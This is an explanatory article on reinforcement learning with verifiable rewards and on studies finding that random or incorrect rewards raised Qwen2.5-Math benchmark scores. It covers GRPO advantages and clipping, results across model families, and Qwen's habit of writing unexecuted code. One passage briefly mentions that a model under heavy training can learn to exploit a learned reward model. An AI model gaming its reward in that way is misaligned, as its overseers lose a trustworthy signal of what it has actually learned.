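# Spurious rewards in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and what the Qwen results show

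## How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer program can check. The model produces several attempts at a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the right ones more likely. The method suits mathematics and programming best, because a program can compare a final number with an answer key or run code against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reported that most open reasoning models relied on RLVR by late 2026.

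*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that certain models improved almost as much on mathematics problems when this training used random or plainly wrong rewards as with correct rewards. Their higher scores therefore can't be explained entirely by the rewards teaching them mathematics. Researchers still disagree about why the models improved, and much of the disagreement is about small details of the training procedure.

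### Where the method came from

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Tülu 3* in November 2024, for the last stage of an openly documented training recipe. The usual method until then was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second network, the reward model, learns from people's preferences how to score a response. Lambert and colleagues replaced the reward model with a function that gives 10 points for a verifiably correct answer and 0 otherwise, and kept the rest of the method. They applied it to models that had already been fine-tuned in other ways, and the gains were modest. Their 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH set.

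Most of this work now uses a slightly older algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it as a variant of the standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), that needs fewer computing resources. PPO typically needs an extra network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how good a result to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares several attempts at the same question with one another. DeepSeek still scored the attempts with a learned reward model, so this was not yet RLVR.

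*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied GRPO directly to a base model, meaning one that has had no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. It used rule-based checks to give two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for laying out the response in the required format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

After that the method spread quickly. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Huan Sun of Ohio State University guessed that almost all reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025 up to September had drawn on R1 in some way. Anyone could download the weights, and training R1 had cost the equivalent of US$294,000 on top of about $6 million for the base model. The reward takes little computation and needs no human annotators. Gupta and Joshi note that people also widely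 assumed a model would find it hard to game. DeepSeek said it avoided learned reward models because a model under heavy training can learn to exploit them.

### One round of training

Suppose the prompt asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3) in simplest radical form. The answer is 3√13.

The training software first samples a group of complete responses, called *rollouts*, from the current model. The rollouts differ because sampling involves chance. The example here uses four rollouts, but real groups are larger. DeepSeek sampled 16 per question for the R1 work and 64 for the DeepSeekMath model.

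A *verifier*, the program that decides whether a response earns the reward, then extracts the final answer from each rollout and compares it with the answer key. The prompt usually tells the model to put that answer in a box so the verifier can find it. For programming tasks, the verifier runs the code against tests. The standard reward, called the *ground-truth reward*, is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

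Next the algorithm converts each reward into an *advantage*: the rollout's reward minus the mean reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. Say the four rollouts turn out like this:

| Rollout | Final answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3√13 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 3√5, after a sign error | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | none, ran out of length | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
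| 4 | 3√13, after two errors that cancel | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

The mean of 1, 0, 0, 1 is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the average squared distance is 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.5. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1.

Finally, the algorithm updates the model's weights to make the text of rollouts 1 and 4 more probable and the text of rollouts 2 and 3 less probable. The software then samples rollouts for new prompts from the updated model, and the cycle repeats. A small academic experiment runs for a few hundred steps, and DeepSeek's run from the base model lasted 10,400.

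The verifier checks only the final answer, so rollout 4, which reached the right answer through lucky errors, gets the same reward as rollout 1, which derived it soundly. A language model writes in tokens (words or fragments of words), and every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. The update therefore makes everything in a rewarded response more likely, including the phrasing, the layout, and the choice to work in prose or computer code, as well as the step that solved the problem. A single group doesn't provide enough information to identify which of these made the answer right. It takes many groups for the features that accompany correct answers to accumulate more positive advantage than the rest.

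The fewer correct rollouts there are in a group, the larger the advantage each one gets. If only one of the four rollouts had been correct, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, giving the correct rollout an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that groups are large because the advantage only measures how a response compares with others in its group, so it takes a fair number of responses to make the advantage informative.

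If all four rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 1 and every reward minus the mean is 0. The differences are also 0 if all four are wrong. The formula strictly gives 0/0 in these cases, so implementations either define the advantage as zero or add a tiny number to the denominator. A problem that the model always or never solves therefore contributes no update from the rewards, and all the learning comes from problems that the model sometimes solves. Such uniform groups are common enough that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters them out.

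### The objective and the clip

In mathematical form, GRPO adjusts the weights to maximise the following quantity, which appears here as in *DeepSeekMath* apart from some lighter notation:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{G\,n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\,A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

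$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

- $q$ is the prompt, $G$ the number of rollouts in the group, $o_i$ the $i$-th rollout, $n_i$ its length in tokens and $o_{i,t}$ its $t$-th token. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts and sampled groups.
- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Reinforcement learning researchers call $\pi$ the *policy*.
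- $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the version of the model that produced the rollouts, so $\rho_{i,t}$ measures how much more or less probable a token has become since then.
- $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $A_i$ its advantage.
- $\varepsilon$ sets the width of the clip.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, often the model as it stood before training, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting.

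Shao and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero, partly because the penalty would have complicated their analysis, and some variants drop the division by length or by the standard deviation. The core of the objective is the product $\rho_{i,t}A_i$, so the objective grows when a token with a positive advantage becomes more probable or one with a negative advantage becomes less probable.

Without a limit, that product would reward changing a token's probability as much as possible on the evidence of one batch of rollouts. *Clipping* stops rewarding a change in a token's probability once it passes a set ratio. The clip function returns $\rho$ unchanged inside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$, and the nearer end of the range otherwise. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the value in Shao and colleagues' experiments, a token that had probability 0.50 when the model produced the rollout has limits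 of 0.40 and 0.60. If the rollout's advantage is +1, the objective increases as the token's probability rises to 0.60 and is flat after that, so the token no longer contributes to the update. If the advantage is −1, the same thing happens as the probability falls to 0.40. The probability can still pass these limits, because all tokens share the same weights and updates on other tokens can change it. If a token from a rollout with a positive advantage has become less probable, the minimum in the formula selects the unclipped term, so the objective still rewards raising the token's probability.

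Clipping can occur only after the model has changed from the version that produced the rollouts. At the first update after sampling, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ are the same model, so every ratio is exactly 1 and nothing is clipped. (This assumes that the software computes the same probabilities both times. Lambert and colleagues switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, because otherwise the two sets of probabilities could differ enough to trigger clipping at once.) Clipping can therefore occur only if the algorithm makes more than one update per batch. The DeepSeekMath run made a single update per batch, so nothing was clipped. For the base-model run in the R1 work, DeepSeek sampled 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 smaller batches with an update for each, so clipping could occur from the second update on. Shao and colleagues' settings were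 16 rollouts for each of 64 prompts and an update after every 128 rollouts, which gives eight updates per batch.

The choice of $\varepsilon$ also varies. DeepSeek set it to 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage. This lets a token's probability grow elevenfold before clipping applies, and it removes the lower limit because a ratio can't fall below zero. The company warned that a lower value can exclude many tokens from the update and hurt performance, and that a higher one may make training unstable.

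### Benchmarks and pass@k

Most of the evidence about RLVR on small models comes from a few sets of mathematics problems. MATH-500 is a standard selection of 500 problems from the larger MATH dataset, covering algebra, number theory and other school and early university topics. The AMC set comes from the American Mathematics Competitions. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is harder and has thirty questions a year, so one question changes a score by more than three percentage points. Researchers report results on the 2024 and 2025 questions separately. The year matters because the 2025 questions are newer than the training data of every model that Shao and colleagues tested.

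The usual score is *pass@1*, the share of problems that the model gets right in a single attempt. On the small sets, where chance affects the score more, researchers often average over several attempts; Shao and colleagues use eight. *Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is $1-0.9^{16}$, or about 81%. Training that made the model succeed on every attempt would raise pass@1 on that problem from 10% to 100%, but pass@16 only from 81% to 100%. Pass@1 shows how reliably the model solves problems, while pass@k with a large enough $k$ gives a rough idea of which problems it can solve at all.

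In early 2024, well before anyone tried rewarding models at random, *DeepSeekMath* reported that reinforcement learning improved its model's accuracy under majority voting but not its pass@k. The paper interprets this as a sign that training made correct answers that were already among the model's likely outputs more dominant, and probably did not add to its fundamental abilities.

### Why so much of the evidence comes from Qwen

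Three model families appear repeatedly in this research: Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2. Qwen2.5 comes in general versions and in Qwen2.5-Math versions, which have had extra mathematical training. The Allen Institute also published OLMo 2's training data, so outsiders can search it for the origin of a behaviour. A suffix such as 7B gives a model's size in billions of parameters, and "Instruct" marks a version that has had instruction tuning.

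Open research relied heavily on Qwen models, which are free to download and strong at mathematics for their size. In Lambert and colleagues' comparison, the 7B Instruct version of Qwen2.5 scored 69.9% on MATH, against 42.5% for the 8B Instruct version of Llama 3.1. The models are also small enough to train on a university budget. One of Shao and colleagues' training runs took about a day on eight GPUs. Once many papers had used Qwen, other researchers had to use it too if they wanted comparable results. Shao and colleagues gave this as one reason for choosing Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They called Qwen the "de facto choice" of the field and listed ten recent papers whose conclusions centred on that one model.

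The way the advantage is calculated also influences which model researchers choose. A model that fails on every rollout produces groups of equal rewards and gets no update from them, so an RLVR experiment needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) tried Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, found that it lacked the basic skills for the task, and settled on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could learn the task and still left room for interesting failures. *BV-Blend* (2026), which proposes a more stable training algorithm, still runs its main experiments on a Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and uses a Llama model only as an additional check.

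Testing a new training method on the model family that improves most readily is sensible for any single study. But if nearly every study does this, a method that works only on that family will appear to work in general.

### The puzzle of spurious rewards

Researchers can test what the rewards contribute by replacing them with spurious ones. A *spurious reward* is unrelated or negatively related to whether the answer is correct. For instance, an *incorrect-label reward* is given when the response matches an answer that the researchers believe is wrong, and a *format reward* is given for any boxed answer, whatever the box contains. The clearest case is the *random reward*, which is assigned by a coin toss regardless of the response.

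If a coin flip decided the reward for each of the four rollouts about the distance between two points, the rewards could be 1, 0, 0, 1. The advantages would again be +1, −1, −1 and +1, and the model would change. But the rollout that ended in 3√5 was just as likely to receive the +1 as the one that ended in 3√13. Chen and colleagues prove that with a fair coin, the advantage is symmetric around zero, so it averages zero for every response, good or bad. Starting with a model that is mostly right doesn't help because, as Shao and colleagues point out, most of the rewarded rollouts would be correct, but so would most of the penalised ones.

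Clipping complicates this calculation once a batch is used for more than one update, but it doesn't depend on the correct answers either. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 when trained with correct ones. This is surprising because a reward with no information about correctness should not, on average, teach a model to answer correctly. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls the result the "spurious-reward paradox".

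## The experiments in which wrong and random rewards improved Qwen models

Shao and colleagues, most of them at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, tested how little supervision RLVR needs by keeping the training procedure fixed and making the reward less and less informative, until it was random. They first released their paper in June 2025. A revised version followed in February 2026 and appeared that year at ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

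In the revision, Shao and colleagues report the same gains from random and correct rewards as in the first version, but interpret them more firmly. They had originally left the exact mechanism to future work. In the revised abstract, they trace the random-reward gains to clipping and warn that random rewards can give Qwen models large gains "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Five rewards in one training set-up

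Every run used GRPO and trained on problems from DeepScaleR, a public collection of mathematics questions with answers that is separate from the test questions. The Qwen2.5-Math models received their default system prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed final answer. Training lasted about 300 steps. The final scores are smoothed over ten steps to reduce noise, while the starting score is a single measurement.

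Shao and colleagues compared five rules for assigning a reward of 0 or 1. The last column of the table shows the rewards each rule would give the four rollouts from the earlier example, which ended in 3√13 (the right answer), 3√5, no answer and 3√13.

| Reward | A rollout earns 1 if | Rewards in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | its answer matches the answer key | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the most common of 64 answers that the model gave before training | 1, 0, 0, 1 if the vote chose 3√13 |
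| Format | it contains at least one box with something in it | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| Incorrect label | its answer matches a majority-vote answer that is wrong | 0, 1, 0, 0 if the vote chose 3√5 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads, with probability 0.5 in the main runs | any pattern |

Shao and colleagues call the majority-vote and format rewards *weak* and the incorrect-label and random rewards *spurious*, although the abstract of their first version uses "spurious" for all four. A majority vote is often right, so a reward based on it carries information about correctness. The format reward carries very little, because it is the same for right and wrong boxed answers and only distinguishes responses that reach an answer from those that don't, so in practice it belongs with the spurious rewards.

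Only the incorrect-label run differed from the others in more than its reward. Shao and colleagues labelled the whole training set by majority vote and kept only the problems whose label was wrong, so this run used a different set of problems, ones that the model usually failed. The labels were wrong answers that the model itself found likely, not arbitrary numbers. Shao and colleagues suggest two ways in which such labels could still help. Many of them are close to the true answer, so a response that matches one may contain mostly sound reasoning. A response can also only match a label if the verifier can extract its answer, so the reward works partly like a format reward. Neither explanation applies to the random reward, which doesn't depend on the response, so it is the cleanest test of the five.

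### The gains on MATH-500

Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500. The table shows its score halfway through training and at the end.

| Reward | After 150 steps | After 300 steps | Total gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.2% | 78.5% | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 76.4% | 76.5% | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | 73.6% | 73.5% | 24.1 |
| Random | 65.0% | 70.8% | 21.4 |
| Format | 71.4% | 63.2% | 13.8 |

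After training with random rewards, the model solved about 107 more of the 500 problems than before. This gain was nearly three quarters as large as the gain from correct rewards, and the gain from incorrect labels was more than four fifths as large. Scores rose markedly within the first 50 steps, though more slowly with random rewards than with the other kinds.

The scores also show that the ranking of the spurious rewards depends on when training stops. The three runs that compared answers with labels had levelled off by step 150, but the random run was still improving, and the format run lost about eight points between steps 150 and 300. The format reward was clearly ahead of the random reward at step 150 but clearly behind it at step 300.

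Earlier figures support the same caution. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the paper, published them in May 2025 in the Interconnects newsletter post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. He reported gains of 24.6 points for correct rewards, 23.2 for majority vote, 21.2 for incorrect labels, 19.8 for format and 15.8 for random. Each figure differs from the June one by three to six points, and the order of format and random is reversed. A difference of a few points between two spurious rewards therefore means little. The gain from each spurious reward is much larger than that, and the model improved consistently when Shao and colleagues repeated the random-reward run with different random seeds.

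The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which started at 36.2% on MATH-500, also improved under all five rewards. But random rewards took more than 100 steps to have much effect and added only 4.9 points on the AMC set.

The text of the paper's first version gives the 7B model's AMC gains as 13.8, 24.1 and 21.4 points for format, incorrect-label and random rewards. These are exactly the MATH-500 gains for the same three rewards, almost certainly because of a copying error, so they are unreliable as AMC results. The paper does report that AMC scores rose under every reward.

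### Older and newer competition questions

On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points with correct rewards, 10.3 with the format reward, and 10.2 with either incorrect labels or random rewards. The spurious rewards therefore gave about two thirds of the gain from correct rewards. The pattern was roughly the same on MATH-500, which has easier questions.

The pattern did not hold on the 2025 AIME, which is too recent to be in the models' training data. Correct rewards kept a clear advantage there, while the changes under the other four reward types ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5. Each AIME score is based on 240 graded answers, so a gain of 10.2 points is about 24 more correct answers, a gain of 4.5 is about 11 more, and a loss of 0.4 is one fewer. Shao and colleagues warn that differences of less than about two points on AIME may not be meaningful.

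*Spurious Rewards* suggests that the AIME 2025 questions are further from what Qwen learned in pretraining, so training has less existing knowledge to draw out. Critics think the model had already seen the older questions. The AIME scores alone can't show which explanation is right, since both predict a drop on new questions. The 2025 questions may also be harder, as the other models in the study also scored lower and gained less on them. But difficulty alone would not obviously explain why correct rewards stayed clearly ahead.

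### Changing the odds of the coin

To test whether the probability of a random reward matters, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.001 and 0. All four non-zero settings raised the MATH-500 score by 15 to 20 points after an initial period of fluctuation, though the time this took varied. With a probability of 0, nothing changed.

The result for 0.001 looks strange at first, because a reward that rare should hardly affect anything. The way GRPO calculates advantages makes it less strange. In a group of 16 rollouts, the chance that none receives a reward is $0.999^{16}$, or about 98.4%, and a group without any reward contributes no update. A batch of 64 prompts contains 1,024 rollouts, so on average about one rollout per batch is rewarded. When that happens, the group's mean reward is 1/16 and its standard deviation is about 0.24, which gives

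$$A_{\text{rewarded}}=\frac{1-\tfrac{1}{16}}{0.242}\approx 3.87,\qquad A_{\text{others}}=\frac{0-\tfrac{1}{16}}{0.242}\approx -0.26.$$

If each rollout had an even chance of being rewarded and eight of the 16 were, every advantage would be +1 or −1. Rare rewards produce few updates, but each one pushes the model strongly towards a single arbitrary response, because dividing by the standard deviation partly makes up for the rarity.

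The run with probability 0 is a useful control because equal rewards leave the weights unchanged. Its score stayed flat, so the gains in the other runs required updates to the model and did not come from repeated testing or some other quirk of the software. Clipping is central to the separate question of why updates in random directions add up to an improvement.

### The same rewards on other models

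Shao and colleagues then trained eight more models with the same five rewards. Two were general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, four were Llama 3 models and two were versions of OLMo 2.

On MATH-500, the general-purpose Qwen model with 7 billion parameters started at 41.6%, and the one with 1.5 billion started at 3.0%. Both improved clearly under every reward except the random one. The paper's strongest evidence for random rewards comes from the two Qwen2.5-Math models, although people often summarise it as showing that random rewards work on Qwen. For the wider Qwen2.5 family, the paper shows that incorrect labels and format rewards help.

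OLMo2-7B started at 9.0%. Correct rewards raised its score substantially, but spurious rewards left it fairly flat. The instruction-tuned version, OLMo2-7B-SFT, started at 21.4% and lost accuracy with format or incorrect-label rewards. Correct rewards improved both OLMo models, so the training set-up was able to teach them even though spurious rewards did not raise their scores.

Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which started at 36.8%, likewise gained from informative rewards but not from spurious ones. On AIME, it was the only non-Qwen model to gain notably from any reward, and it did so only with ground-truth or majority-vote rewards. Across the non-Qwen models, spurious rewards mostly left scores flat or lowered them.

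Shao and colleagues conjecture that models in the same family respond similarly because they learned from similar pretraining data. Their explanation centres on a habit Qwen2.5-Math learned in pretraining, working through problems by writing code that it never runs.

A model's earlier training matters as well as its family. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained with reinforcement learning, barely improved under any reward that Shao and colleagues tried, including correct ones. They think this is probably because the earlier training had already produced the easy gains. If so, wrong and random rewards improve a model only if it has useful behaviour left to bring out, and a Qwen model that has already been through reinforcement learning may have little.

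### Two published methods tested outside Qwen

Shao and colleagues also tested, on all ten models, two training methods that other groups had proposed in 2025, to see whether the methods depended on Qwen.

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), from Zuo and colleagues, trains a model on the test questions without their answers. The model answers each question many times, and a response earns a reward if it agrees with the current majority. This resembles the majority-vote reward above, but the two sets of results are not directly comparable, because TTRL updates its labels as the model changes and tests the model on the same questions it trained on.

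One-shot RL, from Wang and colleagues, trains on a single problem with its correct answer. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 26.0 points, only 3.1 points less than the gain from training on the full dataset with correct answers.

Both methods worked consistently on the Qwen models, where they matched training with correct rewards. With few exceptions, they produced no gain on Llama or OLMo.

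This is good evidence that results from Qwen alone can mislead, but weaker evidence that the methods can't work on other models. For TTRL, Shao and colleagues kept the original settings and did not tune them for each new model, because of the computation required. For one-shot RL, they gave every model the same training problem, although Wang and colleagues had said that different models may need different problems. They also left out the entropy loss, a term in the objective that can improve the method. The set-up mattered even within the Qwen family. Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% on MATH-500 in their run, while the model that Wang and colleagues released scored 71.2% in the same evaluation. If details like these can lower a Qwen model's score by 16 points, they may also hide a gain on Llama.

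Shao and colleagues advise testing new methods on several model families. In the summary for the ICML version, they add that researchers should run spurious rewards as a control. If a new reward improves a model no more than a random reward does, the improvement is not evidence that the new reward contributes anything of its own.

### Replications and newer Qwen models

Within weeks, a team based at Fudan University in Shanghai repeated the central experiment with the same set-up (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Reasoning or Memorization?*). They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards with even odds, as well as rewards for matching wrong majority-vote answers. Both kinds of reward noticeably raised its MATH-500 score. The same rewards had little effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or did harm, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct gained only marginally. These results agree with those of Shao and colleagues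 for all three models. Wu and colleagues accept that the scores rose but dispute what the gains mean, arguing that Qwen had memorised test problems and that the starting score was too low.

There is little evidence on newer Qwen models. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B on six mathematics benchmarks before and after training with incorrect rewards. Qwen3-8B started with high scores and still improved substantially, while the other two scored low both before and after. The effect therefore also appeared in a model newer than Qwen2.5, although Yan and colleagues found weaker signs of memorised answers in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their analysis of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is not a separate replication, because they used the version that Shao and colleagues had already trained.

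That comparison covers one Qwen3 model and one kind of spurious reward. There are no known tests of random rewards on Qwen3, or of any spurious reward on later Qwen generations, so it is unclear whether the 2025 results apply to the Qwen models people use now.

### Gains outside Qwen, and when they appear

Later work has weakened the claim that only Qwen models benefit. Gupta and Joshi note that Chen and colleagues also found gains from random rewards on non-Qwen models. The most detailed results are for OLMo 2, one of the model families whose performance had barely changed in the original study.

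The Allen Institute has released snapshots of OLMo 2 from throughout its training, which began with a long phase on mostly web text and continued with a shorter "mid-training" phase on selected, more task-focused data. *Probe with Participation Trophies* applied 500 steps of reinforcement learning to these snapshots, using newly generated arithmetic word problems. In the snapshot from the end of the first phase, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by only 4.3. In the snapshot from only 5 billion tokens into mid-training, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%.

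The eight runs behind that average split into two groups. Four ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Given the overall average, the other four must have averaged between 8% and 17%, or about where they began. The effect also didn't last. Across twelve mid-training snapshots, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded ten points at only three of them.

These results don't directly contradict the flat OLMo curves in the original study, which came from finished models on harder problems, but they make a single flat curve less convincing as evidence that a reward has no effect. If half the runs from one snapshot improve and half don't, one run per reward could easily miss the effect, and the comparison across families seems to have used about one run per reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B may differ from the other models mainly in how consistently it improves across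 seeds.

The effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. Shao and colleagues trained only on mathematics. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) compared random rewards on that narrow set of prompts with random rewards on a broad mixture. On the broad mixture, the rewards in effect reinforced any response to any prompt and degraded what the model had learned. On the narrow prompts, the model became more certain of responses it was already likely to give, which helped or hurt depending on how accurate those responses were. The paper concludes that spurious rewards improve performance only when the prompts are narrow and the base model already leans strongly towards the target domain, conditions that most reinforcement learning on language models does not meet.

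## The view that training amplifies habits the model already had

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from spurious rewards to what Qwen2.5-Math learned in pretraining. On their view, the model already had several ways of tackling a problem but didn't always use the most reliable one. RLVR makes it use a reliable one more often, so its score rises without it learning any new mathematics, and the reward doesn't need to supply any. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects, takes the results as support for what he calls the elicitation theory of post-training, which holds that the later stages of training mostly draw out useful behaviour the pretrained model already has.

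This view also explains why other model families gained so little. Training can strengthen habits in Llama and OLMo too, but if their common habits don't lead to better answers, the score stays flat or falls. The habit Shao and colleagues studied most closely in Qwen2.5-Math is *code reasoning*, in which the model writes its solution as program code and predicts the output without running the code.

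### Solving problems with code that never runs

The question about the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3) comes from MATH-500, and Shao and colleagues print Qwen2.5-Math-7B's full answer to it. The model states the distance formula, substitutes the coordinates and then switches to Python. Shortened, its program amounts to this:

```python
dx, dy = -4 - 2, 3 - (-6)
print(math.sqrt(dx**2 + dy**2))
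```

The model then writes a line of output, 10.816653826391969. It generated this number token by token, without running the program, and the number matches √117 to 14 decimal places. Because the answer must be in radical form, the model returns to algebra and simplifies √117 to 3√13.

For comparison, Lambert reports in Interconnects that OpenAI's o3, working without code, got about eight decimal places right on a calculation of this kind, while a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model went wrong at the fourth. Qwen's invented output isn't always right, though. Asked to write 999 in base six, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a conversion program and gave its output as 4323, but the correct answer is 4343.

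### Accuracy with and without code

Before reinforcement learning, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained code. Shao and colleagues compared the accuracy of answers with and without code for the four models that used both styles.

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 35.0% (28.0% in the paper's introduction) |
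| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

The paper gives three figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy without code: 35.0% in its table, 28.0% in its introduction and 29% in an appendix. The 28.0% figure matches the model's reported overall starting score, since the weighted average is then 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4. With 35.0%, the average would be 51.8. The share of answers without code is also 35.0%, so that number was probably entered in the wrong row. With the 28.0% figure, the model is 33 points more accurate with code than without it.

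The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT showed the opposite pattern. They nearly always wrote code and did worse with it, although their figures without code come from only about 39 and 10 answers, respectively. OLMo2-7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and the Llama models wrote no code.

These gaps don't prove that code helps or hurts, because the model's choice of style can vary with the problem. Qwen2.5-Math may write code mainly for the kinds of problem it would have solved without it.

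### How code spread during training

The share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers containing code rose to around 90% within 15 training steps under the format, majority-vote and incorrect-label rewards. It rose more slowly under random rewards but eventually reached 95.6%. Under correct rewards it also rose sharply at first, but then fell as the model's prose answers improved.

To see where the extra correct answers came from, Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 test problems into four groups, according to whether the model used code before training and after 150 steps. They then calculated a *partial contribution score* for each group $d$ of the full test set $D$:

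$$C_d=\frac{\text{correct answers in } d \text{ after training}-\text{correct answers in } d \text{ before}}{\text{correct answers in } D \text{ after training}-\text{correct answers in } D \text{ before}}$$

For the format reward, their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Style before and after | Problems | Correct before | Correct after | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, then code | 314 | 191 | 212 | 19% |
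| Code, then prose | 11 | 7 | 5 | −2% |
| Prose, then code | 152 | 36 | 119 | 75% |
| Prose, then prose | 23 | 13 | 21 | 7% |
| All problems | 500 | 247 | 357 | 100% |

Three quarters of the net gain came from problems on which the model switched from prose to code. Averaged over all five rewards, the figure is 58.3%, which is the one the paper reports. That average includes correct rewards and hides a wide range, as the same calculation shows for each reward:

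| Reward | Answers with code after 150 steps | Share of the gain from problems that switched to code |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 47% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 72% | 50% |
| Incorrect label | 86% | 59% |
| Format | 93% | 75% |
| Random | 82% | 82% |

Switching to code mattered most when the reward was random. On the 268 problems that the model answered with code both before and after random-reward training, the number of correct answers fell slightly, from 164 to 155. The model used code more often but didn't get better at using it, which is roughly what the habit explanation predicts. But with correct rewards, the largest share of the gain (43%) came from problems that the model answered in prose both times.

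Still, the score only shows which problems improved, and the switch to code may not be the reason they did. Under random rewards, the model stayed with prose on 33 problems, and its correct answers on them rose from 15 to 31. That gain of 48 percentage points is slightly larger than the 45-point gain on problems where it switched to code. The group is small, but something other than code evidently improved the model's prose answers.

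Qwen2.5-7B improved by moving the other way, from code to prose. Under the rewards that changed its style, 93.9% of its gain came from problems on which it made that switch. Shao and colleagues conclude that training encourages a model to use whichever style it is better at. This fits the view that training amplifies existing habits, but the habit it amplifies isn't always the most common one. Code appeared in 92% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, and the incorrect-label reward still made it rarer. An incorrect-label reward can favour one style over another because some styles produce the labelled answer more often. A random reward can't do this, and it was the only one of the five that didn't clearly improve Qwen2.5-7B.

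### Prompting for code, rewarding it and forbidding it

If writing code causes the gains, making the model write more code should raise its score without training. Shao and colleagues forced every response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, almost the same as the 65.0% it reached after 150 steps of training with random rewards. The 1.5B version rose from 36.2% to 60.4%. The same opening sentence lowered Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2% and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, as expected for models that don't reason well in code. Qwen2.5-1.5B is harder to explain, because it never wrote code unprompted but still rose from 3.0% to 13.0%.

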